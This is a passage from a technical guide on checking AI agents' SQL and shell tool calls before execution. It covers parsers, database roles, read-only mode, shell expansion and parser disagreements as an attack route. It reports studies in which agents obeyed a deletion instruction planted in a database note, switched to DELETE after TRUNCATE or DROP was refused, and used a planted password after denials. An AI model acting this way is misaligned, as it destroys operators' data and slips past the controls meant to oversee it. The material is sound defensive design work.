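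MySQL has a similar setting for double quotation marks, `ANSI_QUOTES`. By default, MySQL treats `"status"` in `DELETE FROM orders WHERE "status" = 'void'` as a string, which never equals `'void'`, so the statement deletes nothing. With `ANSI_QUOTES` on, `"status"` is a column name, and the statement deletes every void order.

### General parsers and the server's own parser

An operator can parse SQL with a parser that covers many dialects, such as SQLGlot, or with the database server's own parser. The library libpg_query provides PostgreSQL's parser. Its Rust version, docs.rs' *pg_query 6.2.0*, compiles parts of the server's source code and returns the same internal tree that the server would build.

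An and colleagues tested both kinds on `SELECT` queries from the servers' own test suites. They counted a success if a parser could turn a query into a tree, print it, and get the same text after a second round:

| Queries from | PostgreSQL's parser | SQLGlot, general mode | SQLGlot, set to the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 100.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| MySQL | 76.4% | 86.9% | 97.4% |
| DuckDB | 72.4% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
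| ClickHouse | 47.0% | 68.6% | 94.0% |

Almost all the failures were parsing errors. These make a checker only slightly less safe, because it can label the query unclassified, but a wrong parse tree is worse. On the PostgreSQL queries, the table names that SQLGlot found matched those from PostgreSQL's parser in only 79% of cases, even in the PostgreSQL mode. That is nine percentage points below its success rate in the first test, which suggests that it parsed some queries without an error but found different tables. Test suites are full of unusual syntax, so SQLGlot would probably do better on everyday queries.

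An and colleagues' own tool, SQLFlex, uses a language model to break up whatever an ordinary parser can't read. It handled 96.9% of the PostgreSQL queries, but it takes several seconds per query on average. It also doesn't guarantee correctness, so a parsing error is more useful to a shield than SQLFlex's guess, even a good one. An and colleagues leave correctness-critical uses to future work.

Reusing the server's parser works only if the versions match. T2 Linux's *libpg_query* package, for instance, is at version 18.0.0, one major version behind the server, so new syntax such as `REPACK` fails to parse, which is safe but inconvenient. The parser also has no access to the server's catalogue of tables, views and functions, so the checker has to look up what each name in the parse tree refers to.

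### Controls inside the database

The server can enforce its own limits after it parses a statement and looks up every name. These limits hold even if the checker misread the text.

With a prepared statement, the operator writes the SQL in advance with placeholders for values, as in `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = $1`. The server parses this text before it receives the value, so no value can turn into a command. The operator can offer each prepared statement to the agent as a separate tool, which gives every call a known class, but the agent then can't write its own queries. If the agent writes the whole statement, the only protection from preparing it is that PostgreSQL accepts just one statement at a time.

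A role is a database account with a set of privileges. A role that has only `SELECT` and `INSERT` on the application's tables can't delete an order, however the agent writes the SQL. Functions are again the exception, because any role may call a new function by default, and the function's author can make it run with the author's privileges instead of the caller's. The operator has to revoke access to such functions separately.

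Views and row-level security limit which data a role can reach. A view can leave out columns such as home addresses, and the role doesn't need access to the underlying table. Row-level security attaches a condition to a table so that each role can read or change only certain rows. The table's owner is normally exempt from this condition, so the agent shouldn't connect as the owner.

### What PostgreSQL's read-only mode prevents

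A transaction is a group of statements that succeed or fail together, and PostgreSQL can run one in read-only mode. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists what the mode forbids. The table adds locking reads, which PostgreSQL also refuses, and several actions that remain possible:

| Action in a read-only transaction | Result |
|---|---|
| `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `MERGE` or `COPY FROM` into an ordinary table | refused |
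| The same commands on a temporary table | allowed |
| `CREATE`, `ALTER`, `DROP`, `TRUNCATE`, `COMMENT`, `GRANT`, `REVOKE` | refused |
| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` or `EXECUTE` of a refused command | refused |
| Locking reads of an ordinary table | refused |
| Advisory locks, which applications use to coordinate | allowed |
| `ANALYZE`, `VACUUM`, `LISTEN`, `NOTIFY` | allowed |
| Exporting rows to a file on the server with `COPY TO` | allowed, if the role has the privilege |
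| Changing rows on another server through the extension `postgres_fdw` | allowed before version 19, refused since |

PostgreSQL's documentation describes read-only transactions as a high-level notion of read-only that "does not prevent all writes to disk". Developers have long known the documented list is incomplete. Ishii, in *Document bug regarding read only transactions*, noted that `ANALYZE`, `VACUUM`, `LISTEN` and `NOTIFY` run in read-only transactions but not on a standby, a copy of the database that only follows the main server.

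Read-only mode would stop the first four of the five statements classified earlier. `archive_order(7)` would run until it reached a write to an ordinary table. If the function sent an email instead, read-only mode wouldn't stop it.

A PostgreSQL session's read-only setting is only a default, and the session can override it for a single transaction, so postgresqlco.nf, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, describes it as "not really a security setting". *SQL Query Engine* (2026), which translates questions into PostgreSQL queries, sets its connections to read-only and calls this a hard boundary. The setting is a good defence against accidental writes and much more reliable than an instruction in a prompt. To stop an agent that is trying to write, the operator also has to withhold write privileges from the role or connect the agent to a standby.

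Read-only mode can back up a checker. In the running example, `run_sql` can keep two connections, one of them read-only, and use that one for everything the checker classes as a read. If the checker mistakes a delete for a read, the server refuses it. The tool can also send SQL rebuilt from the checked tree instead of the original text, as described in the section on executing only what was checked.

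### Studies of agents with database access

Kaya and colleagues compared a restricted role with a list of forbidden patterns. They wrote 22 typical mistakes as scripts and ran them on several servers. The role followed each vendor's advice for least privilege, so it could read, insert, update and delete but not change the schema. The list used text patterns and no parser. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, the two controls prevented these shares of the mistakes that would otherwise have destroyed protected rows for good:

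| Mistake | Restricted role | Pattern list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Schema change | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Mass delete | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Mass update | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Cleaning up production instead of staging | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Statements written to evade the list | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

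The role did well on mistakes that its privileges covered. The list's perfect score on mass updates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kaya and colleagues wrote the list and the mistakes in the same week. The list blocks updates without a `WHERE` clause, and all the mass updates in the test were of that kind.

They then gave ordinary tasks with hidden hazards to live agents driven by small open-weights models. On PostgreSQL, agents with full privileges destroyed protected rows in 59 of 432 trials, and agents with the restricted role did so in 22. Most of that difference came from a backup table that the restricted role couldn't drop. Excluding that table, the count was 21 of 432 for each group.

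In about half of those 21 losses, a support note in the database contained an instruction to delete cancelled orders, and the agent obeyed it with a plain `DELETE`, which the role allowed. In a task that asked agents to free disk space, some tried to truncate or drop a table, were refused, and then used `DELETE` to remove that table's rows. This happened in 6 of the task's 36 PostgreSQL trials and 8 of its 36 MySQL trials. A shield that blocks one way of emptying a table but permits another allows the same workaround. In the running example, both ways need at least a person's approval.

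Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the privileges would work the same way for them. The roles reduced success on routine tasks only slightly, by at most nine percentage points, although on three of the servers the agents did too badly even without the roles for a drop to show.

A case study in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that, to guard against instructions hidden in database rows, the model write a program that queries the database and processes the results. The model never reads the results itself, so a support note can't influence it. The case study also relies on database access rights. It rejects asking a person to approve every step, because the number of approval requests grows with every question and every query.

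Reads need limits too, and *FactGate* (2026) tested one in a pilot with 36 agent runs. Its gateway counts how much data an agent has seen in total, which row-level security doesn't do. In one task, the agent had to list a department's receipts of at least 1,000 and say how many receipts there were altogether. It counted the rows, then asked for all of them. With row-level security alone, the server returned the full listing because the agent was allowed to see every row. The gateway refused the full listing in all nine runs. The agent read the error, added the filter `amount >= 1000`, and completed the task in a median of five steps.

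### What a statement type hides

A statement type doesn't include the tables and columns involved. Both of Kaya and colleagues' controls failed to stop a cleanup that ran on production instead of staging, because the statement was otherwise correct. Reads also differ by table. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in an application table, and agents with restricted roles read and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the server had denied them a request. The running example therefore needs zones for tables, like those for directories. Reading a table that may contain secrets should move the agent to the exposed state.

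The number of rows is missing as well:

| Statement | Rows deleted |
|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` | at most one, if `id` is unique |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0` | probably all |
| `DELETE FROM orders` | all |

Testing for a `WHERE` clause only separates `DELETE` statements that have one from those that don't. A better class is "delete at most one row". A statement belongs to it if the `WHERE` clause requires a unique column to equal a fixed value and joins any further conditions with `AND`. The checker can confirm this from the parse tree and the table's definition.

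For other deletes, the checker can use plain `EXPLAIN`, which shows the query plan and an estimate of the rows involved, as PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* describes. The estimate is based on statistics and can be far off. The tool can instead run the delete inside a transaction, check the actual row count, and roll back if it is too high.

Even an exact count can miss rows in other tables. If the `orders` table refers to `customers` with `ON DELETE CASCADE`, deleting one customer also deletes that customer's orders, but PostgreSQL reports only one deleted row. It carries out the cascade with the rights of the owner of `orders`, so the agent's role needs no permission to delete orders. A trigger, a function that the server runs whenever a table changes, can do almost anything else, such as writing to another table or notifying a program that ships goods.

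The statement's text doesn't show cascades or triggers, but the database catalogue lists both. The checker can follow cascades from table to table and put a delete in the "at most one row" class only if it finds no cascades and no triggers that the operator hasn't reviewed.

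## Why shell commands are hard to classify

A checker can use an SQL parser to find which tables and functions a statement names. But the text of a shell command may not even contain the name of the program it starts, because the shell fills in parts of the line while running it.

In the running example, every `bash` call is still unclassified. The tool passes its text to bash, the usual shell on Linux. Once the checker knows which programs a call starts and with which arguments, it can reuse the classes of the other tools, such as the `read_file` classes for `cat`. But it is hard to work out the programs and arguments before the shell runs the command.

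### What a shell does with a line

Most shells roughly follow POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems. The current version, from The Open Group (2024), sets out the order in which a shell works through its input. Suppose the variable `dir` contains the word `notes`, and the agent sends this line to count the lines in some text files:

```sh
wc -l $dir/*.txt > "line counts.txt"  # all notes
```

The shell takes nine steps:

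1. **Tokens.** It divides the text into words and operators. The words are `wc`, `-l`, `$dir/*.txt` and `"line counts.txt"`, and the only operator is `>`. It drops the comment.
2. **Quoting.** The quotation marks stop the space in the file name from ending the word. Single quotes protect every character between them, while double quotes leave `$`, backquotes and some backslashes active.
3. **Aliases.** If `wc` is an alias, the shell replaces it with the alias's text and tokenises that text.
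4. **Structure.** It groups the tokens into simple commands, and groups those into pipelines, lists, loops and conditionals. This line is one simple command with a redirection.
5. **Expansions.** It replaces `$dir` with `notes`. In the same step it replaces `~` with the home directory, does arithmetic, and carries out command substitutions, which means running any command inside `$( )` and inserting the output.
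6. **Word splitting.** If an unquoted expansion contains spaces, the shell splits the result into several words. `notes` has none.
7. **Filename patterns.** It replaces `notes/*.txt` with the matching files, say `notes/april.txt` and `notes/may.txt`, and then removes the quotation marks from the other file name.
8. **Redirections.** It opens `line counts.txt` for output and empties the file if it already exists.
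9. **Launch.** It looks for `wc` among its functions and built-in commands, then in the directories listed in the variable `PATH`, and starts it with `-l` and the two file names.

The order in which the shell carries out a command's steps affects the command's class. With `>`, the shell empties the output file before it starts the program, so in `sort names.txt > names.txt`, `sort` reads an empty file and the list is lost. A checker that considered only the program `sort` would class this command as a read.

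The shell parses a line before it expands anything, so the text an expansion produces can't add a command. If `x` contains `tea; date`, then `echo $x` prints `tea; date` and doesn't run `date`. A syntax tree therefore contains every simple command in the line, even if some of their words are still unknown. The main exceptions are `eval`, which runs its arguments as a new line of shell code, and programs such as `bash` that accept code as an argument.

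Expansion can still change what a command does. If `dir` is empty, the pattern above becomes `/*.txt`, and `wc` looks in the root directory. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) mentions a script from the games platform Steam that wiped hard drives because of a misunderstanding about expansion.

### What exactly is ambiguous

The same command text can start different programs, pass them different arguments or open different files, depending on which shell runs it and on the shell's state, which includes variables, files, aliases and options. The checker has only the text for certain. It can still assign the command to a class if every combination of shell and state that might apply leads to the same class. It doesn't need to predict the exact arguments, as long as it can rule out those that would change the class.

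Some words have different roles in different positions. In `CC=gcc make`, the first word sets a variable for `make`, but in `make CC=gcc` the same text is an ordinary argument. In `ls notes#1`, the `#` is part of a file name, but in `ls notes #1` it starts a comment. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, give a more confusing example:

```sh
for do in for do in echo done; do echo $do; done
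```

This is a valid loop with a variable called `do`, and it prints the words `for`, `do`, `in`, `echo` and `done` on separate lines. A newline can have any of four meanings, depending on where it occurs. The characters `$((` can start either a calculation or a command substitution, and POSIX requires the shell to try the calculation first.

In all these cases, the role of a single word or character is ambiguous, but the whole line has one correct reading, which a sufficiently complete parser can find without knowing s. The formal grammar in the standard is also slightly ambiguous. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) reports five conflicts in it, all of which concern newlines and don't significantly affect the resulting tree.

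Run-time state is a harder problem, because no parser can supply it. Suppose that `dir` contains `docs`, and that the directory `docs` holds `a.md` and `b.md`. Bash then expands `ls $dir/*.md` to `ls docs/a.md docs/b.md`. A single change can produce a different command:

| Change | Resulting command |
|---|---|
| Variable: `dir` contains `old docs` | `ls old docs/a.md docs/b.md` |
| Files: `docs` contains no `.md` files | `ls` with the literal argument `docs/*.md` |
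| Alias: `ls` stands for `ls -l` | `ls -l docs/a.md docs/b.md` |
| Option: `set -f` has turned filename patterns off | `ls` with the literal argument `docs/*.md` |
| Shell: zsh, and `dir` contains `old docs` | `ls` with the `.md` files in a directory called `old docs` |

The last row differs from the first because zsh, the default shell on macOS, normally doesn't split a variable's value at spaces. Such differences between shells remain even when the checker has access to the whole state. For example, bash parses `[[ pear > apple ]]` as a comparison of two words. Dash, which many Linux systems use for scripts, has no `[[` syntax, so it parses `>` as a redirection and creates or empties a file called `apple`.

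POSIX permits many of these differences. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in the parts that concern the shell. One unspecified case is a `break` inside a function that a loop calls:

```sh
f() { break; echo hi; }; while true; do f; break; done
```

Most shells ignore the first `break` and print "hi". Zsh and the old version of bash that Apple ships leave the loop at once and print nothing. A checker based on the second behaviour would wrongly mark the command after the first `break` as unreachable.

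### Smoosh, an executable definition of the shell

Greenberg and Blatt wrote a formal semantics for the shell, a mathematical definition of each step the shell takes. Their definition also runs as a working shell called Smoosh, so they could test it. Smoosh failed none of the 418 tests in the official POSIX suite that don't depend on language settings. Bash failed 4 in its strict POSIX mode and 8 in its default mode. Dash failed 20, yash 22, ksh 23 and mksh 35, and zsh could not run the suite.

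These counts come from old versions of the shells, and a failed test often concerns an obscure feature. Still, none of the established shells passed every test, so a checker can't rely on the standard alone. Errors in the test suite make Smoosh's perfect score weaker evidence that it is correct. Greenberg and Blatt found ten such errors while using the suite.

Smoosh can also run in a simulated system and show every step of expansion and evaluation. A checker could in principle use such a simulation to preview a command, but Smoosh's simulation follows only one path through the code and can't run external programs or simulate redirections to files. Smoosh also uses dash's parser, so it can't parse common bash extensions such as `[[`.

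### How much a parser can read in advance

Jeannerod and colleagues measured how many real scripts a parser can read without running them. They collected the 31,832 scripts that Debian, a Linux distribution, runs when it installs, upgrades or removes packages. They excluded the bash and Perl scripts and one compiled program, which left 31,521 scripts for the POSIX shell. Their parser read 31,484 of these (99.88%), taking an average of 12 milliseconds per script.

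The parser first tries to read a word like `for` as a keyword. If that causes a syntax error, it goes back and treats it as an ordinary word. *Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) describes the released version, which covers a "well-defined and realistic subset" of the language.

The parser can't cover the whole language, because aliases can make the structure of a line depend on earlier results. Jeannerod and colleagues give an example like this:

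```sh
if ./check; then
  alias x="ls"
else
  alias x=""
fi
x for i in a b; do echo $i; done
```

If the program `./check` succeeds, the last line starts with `ls for i in a b`, and the `do` that follows is a syntax error. If `./check` fails, `x` is removed and the line is a loop. A parser would have to predict whether an arbitrary program succeeds, which no algorithm can do in general. The shell avoids the problem by running each complete command before tokenising the next.

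Morbig supports aliases only where it can track them. According to Debian's *morbig(1)*, it applies aliases that a script defines at the top level and reports an error for any defined inside a loop or conditional. This restriction had almost no effect on the Debian scripts, which contained two alias definitions, both at the top level. `eval` appeared 42 times in 30 scripts, and a parser can't determine in advance what code `eval` will run.

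The 99.88% is encouraging, but a checker may not be able to classify that share of an agent's commands. Jeannerod and colleagues point out that a successful parse doesn't show that the syntax tree is correct. In their 2018 talk, Régis-Gianas and Treinen asked whether people should trust Morbig yet and answered "Of course NO!" The scripts also follow Debian's packaging rules, and the study excluded bash scripts, which agents often write.

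Even a correct syntax tree may not show what values a command's arguments will take. Of the 3,564 `for` loops in the Debian scripts, 1,147 ran over a list containing a variable, 213 over one containing a command substitution and 126 over one containing a filename pattern. Better analysis could determine some of these values, for example where a script sets a variable only once, but few tools do this. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) write that the shell still relies on surface-level syntax checks, although they argue that deeper analysis before execution is feasible.

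### Four ways to read a command

The simplest checker compares the whole text of a command with a pattern. For example, `npm test*` matches every command that starts with `npm test`, including one that goes on to run another program. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes patterns that try to limit a command's arguments as "fragile". A pattern meant to match downloads from one site can miss a command that puts an option before the address, uses another protocol, reaches the site through a redirect or keeps the address in a variable.

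If an allow rule's pattern misses a command, the user only gets an unnecessary question, but if a deny rule's pattern misses one, the command may run. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

A tokeniser finds the boundaries between commands before looking for their names. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft based on the parser that handles shell permissions in its Copilot SDK, describes such a tokeniser. It reads the text character by character and tracks whether it is inside quotation marks or a command substitution. Outside them, it splits the text at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks. In each piece, it skips variable assignments and certain keywords and takes the next word as the command name. It returns the list of names without duplicates.

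This method is small enough to specify completely, and the draft requires only 15 basic tests. But it lists only command names, without their arguments, so `git status` and `git push` both appear as `git`. GitHub states that the parser is "not a shell sandbox" and that a name in its output doesn't prove that the command is safe. If the parser finds no name, the software around it must refuse the command unless a rule matches the command's full text exactly.

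As with SQL, the checker can instead build a syntax tree and accept only the node types on its list. Writing the list takes work. The trees that Jeannerod and colleagues built have 108 types of node, and bash adds syntax of its own. A checker can start with a few, such as simple commands, pipelines and redirections, and add others as the operator needs them. This is safe only if the checker's parser reads the text as bash does. (The next section gives measurements of how often such parsers disagree.)

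The strictest method accepts only commands with no expansions. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how its coding agent Codex does this when deciding which commands may run outside the sandbox. If a script consists only of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, Codex parses it into separate lists of arguments, compares each list with the operator's rules, and applies the strictest decision it finds. If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a substitution, a filename pattern or control flow, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as a single call to the shell.

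For commands inside the subset, the text contains the exact arguments, so variables and files can't change them. The checker still has to know which program each name refers to. Outside the subset, an operator should be careful with general rules, because a rule that allowed every call starting with `bash -lc` would also allow all the scripts that Codex declined to split.

Codex's rules match from the start of the argument list. A rule for `gh pr view`, which shows a proposed code change, covers `gh pr view 7888` but not the same command with an option between `pr` and `view`. The operator can add examples that a rule should and shouldn't match to catch mistakes, and Codex tests them when it loads the rules file.

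Four harmless commands show how the results differ:

| Command | Text pattern `npm test*` | GitHub's tokeniser | Syntax tree with accepted nodes | Codex's strict subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git status && npm test` | no match | `git`, `npm` | two commands with their arguments | two commands with their arguments |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | no match | `timeout` | `npm test`, if the checker has a rule for `timeout` | one command starting with `timeout` |
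| `npm test > log.txt` | match | `npm` | `npm test` and a write to `log.txt` | one undivided script |
| `for f in *.md; do wc -l "$f"; done` | no match | `wc` | a loop, a pattern and `wc` with an unknown file name | one undivided script |

The pattern and the tokeniser both miss the write in the third command. Codex's method also misses it, but doesn't classify the command as a plain `npm test`. A tree-based checker needs a rule for filename patterns to handle the loop. `*.md` matches only names in the current directory, but one of those could be a link to a file elsewhere, or could start with a hyphen and be treated as an option.

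### Compound commands and wrappers in Claude Code

Claude Code parses a compound command by splitting it at the usual operators, including `&` and line breaks, and then matches each part separately against text patterns. The command runs without a permission prompt only if every part is either allowed by a rule or on a built-in list of read-only commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. A deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part, even one inside a command substitution or a loop.

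When a user approves a compound command permanently, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule for `npm test` only, since `git status` is read-only. `npm test` then runs without approval in the future, whatever comes before it on the line.

Some programs exist only to run another program in a particular way. `timeout 30 npm test`, for example, runs the tests and stops them after 30 seconds. Claude Code removes a fixed set of such wrappers before matching:

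| What comes first | How Claude Code treats it |
|---|---|
| `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf`, `command`, `builtin`, `noglob` | removes it and matches the inner command |
| `xargs` without options | removes it and matches the inner command |
| `xargs` with options | matches it as an `xargs` command |
| A variable assignment | deny and ask rules ignore it; allow rules ignore it only for certain variables known to be safe |
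| `watch`, `setsid`, `ionice`, `flock` | no general allow rule can approve it |
| `npx`, `docker exec`, `devbox run` and similar | keeps it, so rules must name it |

The last row requires care from the operator because `devbox run` executes whatever follows it, so a rule that allows everything after `devbox run` allows any program. Anthropic recommends a separate rule, such as `devbox run npm test`, for each inner command.

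A rule that allows a command doesn't cover the files in its redirections, which must pass the file rules described earlier. The files that `tee` writes must pass them too, since `tee` copies its input to a file without any redirection. If an output target starts with `~` or contains a filename pattern, a person has to approve it. Targets that aren't stored files, such as `/dev/null`, need no check.

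Claude Code can still prompt the user about commands on the read-only list. It does so when a command contains an unquoted filename pattern and the program has options that can write files or run code (see the section on dangerous differences inside one class), because a file name that matches the pattern might be treated as one of those options. It also prompts the user before a command changes special variables such as `PATH`, which determines where the shell looks for programs, or `IFS`, which determines where the shell splits words.

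Changing directory needs extra checks because it affects every relative path that follows. If `docs` exists, `cd docs; cat plan.md` reads `docs/plan.md`. If it doesn't, `cd` fails and the shell reads `plan.md` in the current directory. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, the shell wouldn't run `cat` if `cd` failed. Claude Code asks the user when it can't determine which directory a redirection after `cd` refers to. It also asks when a command changes to another directory and then runs `git`, since git can run programs called hooks that belong to the directory.

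If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks a person instead of treating the command as read-only. An unfinished line such as `npm test &&` counts as unparseable, so an allow rule for npm doesn't approve it. Claude Code also always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, because they are too long for it to analyze. This limit is easy to justify, since a person can't review such a command quickly either, and the agent can usually put long text in a file.

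### From command to class

In the running example, the class of a `bash` call can be the set of its parts' classes. There are finitely many such sets, so the shield's table stays finite. But the shield can't allow a call just because it would allow each part separately. If one call in the clean state both reads a secret file and fetches an external page, the call may send the secret to the page before the shield can move to the exposed state. The shield must therefore refuse any call whose set contains both a secret read and an external fetch.

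This also refuses calls that fetch the page first and read the secret afterwards. The checker could permit those by passing the parts to the shield in order when `;` or `&&` separates them. It couldn't do this for a pipeline, because the shell runs all the programs in it at the same time.

The checker also needs to control the state s as far as it can. Suppose the tool starts a new bash for every call, without aliases, functions or start-up files, and with fixed values for `PATH` and the other variables that affect these commands. The operator permits writes to ordinary workspace files. From the workspace, the agent sends:

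```sh
cd docs && timeout 10 grep -n 'release date' plan.md | head -n 3 > dates.txt
```

The checker works through it as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 words and 3 operators |
| Tree | `cd docs`, then, if that succeeds, a pipeline of two commands, the second with a redirection |
| Accepted nodes | every node is on the list, and there are no variables, filename patterns or substitutions |
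| Wrapper | `timeout 10` only limits the time, so the inner command is `grep` |
| Directory | `docs` leads to `/home/ana/project/docs` |
| Programs | `grep` reads `plan.md`, and `head` reads only the output of `grep` |
| Paths | `plan.md` and `dates.txt` both lead to files in the workspace |
| Class | workspace read and workspace write |

The shield permits the call and stays in the clean state. If the agent had joined the parts with a semicolon, a failed `cd` would have left `grep` and the redirection in the parent directory. The checker would then have had to resolve both files in both directories, and could have assigned the same class only if all four paths led to the workspace.

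The documented checkers extract less information from this line. GitHub's tokeniser returns `cd`, `timeout` and `head`. Codex doesn't split the script, because it contains a redirection. Claude Code can recognise `cd`, `grep` and `head` as read-only, but it must still check the redirection, and it must ask the user if it can't determine which directory `dates.txt` belongs to.

Now suppose the agent wants to display the plan and sends a shorter command:

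```sh
cd docs && $PAGER plan.md
```

By convention, `PAGER` contains the name of the user's preferred program for viewing text. The checker can parse this line without difficulty, and it will probably do nothing worse than show a file. But the tree contains a variable where the program's name should be:

| Value of `PAGER` | What bash tries to run |
|---|---|
| `less` | `less` with the argument `plan.md` |
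| `less -N` | `less` with the arguments `-N` and `plan.md` |
| empty or not set | a program called `plan.md` |

In the last case, bash follows the POSIX rule that if the first word expands to nothing, the next word becomes the command name. `PAGER` could also name a program that sends its input to another computer. The call could belong to a class that the shield blocks in the exposed state, or run a program for which the checker has no rule, so it must stay unclassified.

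The tool could let the checker look up `PAGER` and replace the variable with its value, provided bash then runs that exact command. Refusing the call and telling the agent why is simpler. The agent can then send `cat docs/plan.md`, which the checker can classify as a workspace read.

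## When the checker and the interpreter read the same text differently

A checker can apply its own rules correctly and still be wrong about what a call will do, because the interpreter parses the text again with different software. Suppose the agent submits a payment of `1.250` US dollars. The checker treats the dot as a decimal point, gets 125 cents and puts the payment in the small band. The payment service uses German number formats, in which a dot separates thousands, so it pays out 1,250 dollars. The shield should have blocked this payment, but testing the checker alone would not reveal the error, because 125 cents is correct under the checker's convention.

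### What the shield's guarantee covers

From a text s, the checker derives a structure p(s) and the interpreter derives a structure q(s). In the example, p(s) is 125 cents and q(s) is 125,000 cents. The checker computes the class from p(s), and the soundness condition then guarantees that a call with the structure p(s) is safe in the current state. But the interpreter carries out q(s), so if the two structures differ, the guarantee does not cover the call that runs.

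The two structures, p(s) and q(s), can differ as long as they belong to the same class. If the programs disagree only about the text of a payment reference, for example, the payment stays in the same amount band and the shield's answer is still right.

Misclassifying an argument can cause problems even when the shield permits both classes, because the class also determines the shield's next state. In the clean state, for example, the shield permits reads of both workspace and secret files, but only reading a secret file should move it to the exposed state.

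The checker can also mistake a harmless call for a dangerous one, but this results only in a needless refusal. An attacker who can influence the text will look for the opposite case, in which p(s) is harmless and q(s) is not.

### From network monitors to formal grammars

Security researchers described this problem for network monitors in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system searches copies of network packets for signs of an attack, which requires predicting how the receiving machine will treat each packet. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that the packets don't contain enough information to predict this. Two machines may follow different rules, so one accepts a damaged packet that the other discards. The receiver may also discard a good packet because it has run out of memory, and the monitor has no simple way to find out. Shell commands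 have the same two problems, since shells differ in their syntax and the text doesn't reveal the values of variables.

Ptacek and Newsham described two ways to exploit such differences. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts data that the receiver discards. For example, a monitor that searches for the word "payroll" might reassemble "payxroll" and find no match, while the receiver drops the "x" and gets "payroll". In an evasion attack, the receiver accepts data that the monitor misses. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and all four were vulnerable to both attacks.

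They also pointed out that a passive monitor fails open, meaning traffic keeps flowing if it crashes. A shield stands between the agent and its tools, so it can fail closed, but only if the surrounding software treats a crash or timeout in the checker as a refusal. This matters because an attacker may be able to cause either one with a specially crafted argument.

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) connected disagreements between parsers to the mathematics of grammars. It formalised the "parse tree differential attack", in which an attacker gives two parsers the same input and looks for differences between the resulting trees.

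By 2016, there were well-known cases outside network monitoring. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes one in Android, where one component verified the signature on an app package and another installed the app. The two interpreted the package file differently, so an attacker could get the phone to install contents that the first component had never verified. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs. Another case involved the certificates that prove a website's identity. Researchers found more than 20 differences in how software libraries read them, and some of these differences let an attacker obtain a certificate for an obscure name that a browser would read as a trusted one.

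Momot and colleagues advocate language-theoretic security (LangSec), in which a programmer defines acceptable input with a grammar, keeps that grammar as simple as possible, and rejects anything that doesn't conform before any other code uses it. They reviewed 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and by their own estimate, following these principles would have prevented 35. Most of the 35 involved late or lenient validation rather than two parsers that disagreed. The review still suggests that reading input correctly is hard, even for a widely used security library with published standards to follow.

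### Why no program can check agreement in general

Whether a program can check that two parsers always agree depends on the language they parse. Such a program can exist for regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. It can also exist for deterministic context-free languages, whose texts may nest to any depth but can be parsed from left to right using a stack, with only one possible move at each step. For context-free grammars in general, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of grammars. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* therefore advises designers to use only the first two kinds of language wherever security depends on parsers being equivalent. According to Momot and colleagues, JSON can stay within this limit.

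A checker needs more than proof that two grammars accept exactly the same texts, which is the question the theorems address, because parsers can accept the same texts and build different trees. For example, two calculators might both accept `8 - 4 - 2`, but one would work from the left and get 2 while the other would work from the right and get 6. The SQL expression that gave three results on three database systems is another example.

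Real parsers are also programs, not grammars, and many are hand-written. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for almost any question about what an arbitrary program does. The shell is well outside the safe classes anyway, because an alias can make the structure of a line depend on whether an earlier program succeeded.

If text length is limited and parsing always finishes, it is decidable in principle whether the two parsers ever read a text differently, because there are only finitely many texts to try. But there are about 10^19,777 texts of 10,000 printable ASCII characters, so nobody could try them all.

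It may still be possible to prove that one particular pair of parsers agrees. A designer can also shrink the language until agreement is easy to establish, use the interpreter's own parser in the checker, or test for disagreements, though testing can't show that none remain.

### How ParseGap defines and tests a failure

Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, tested the checkers of eight coding agents against bash. The study calls such a checker a parse-then-shell gate. The gate parses a command s and applies its rules to the result:

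δ(s) = rules(p(s)), which is *allow*, *ask* or *deny*

If the answer is *allow*, the gate passes s to a system shell and does not use p(s) again. It may also choose how to confine the command, such as whether to run it in a sandbox. All eight agents worked this way in the modes that Li tested.

An input is *active* if running it in bash without confinement causes at least one effect that the policy prohibits. Only program starts and lasting changes to files count as effects. A *violation* is an active input that the gate allows. These definitions exclude texts that look dangerous but do nothing, such as a malformed line that bash rejects, because a large number of them could make a checker seem better or worse than it is.

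Li distinguishes three boundaries at which the gate's decision and the execution can diverge, and a single violation may involve more than one:

| Boundary | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Parse | The gate and bash divide the text into different commands or words, and this difference leads the gate to allow it |
| Utility | They agree on the commands and words, but a program's arguments, a variable assignment or a redirection causes a prohibited effect |
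| Confinement | The gate runs the command with less confinement than the user configured, and the user's setting would have prevented the effect |

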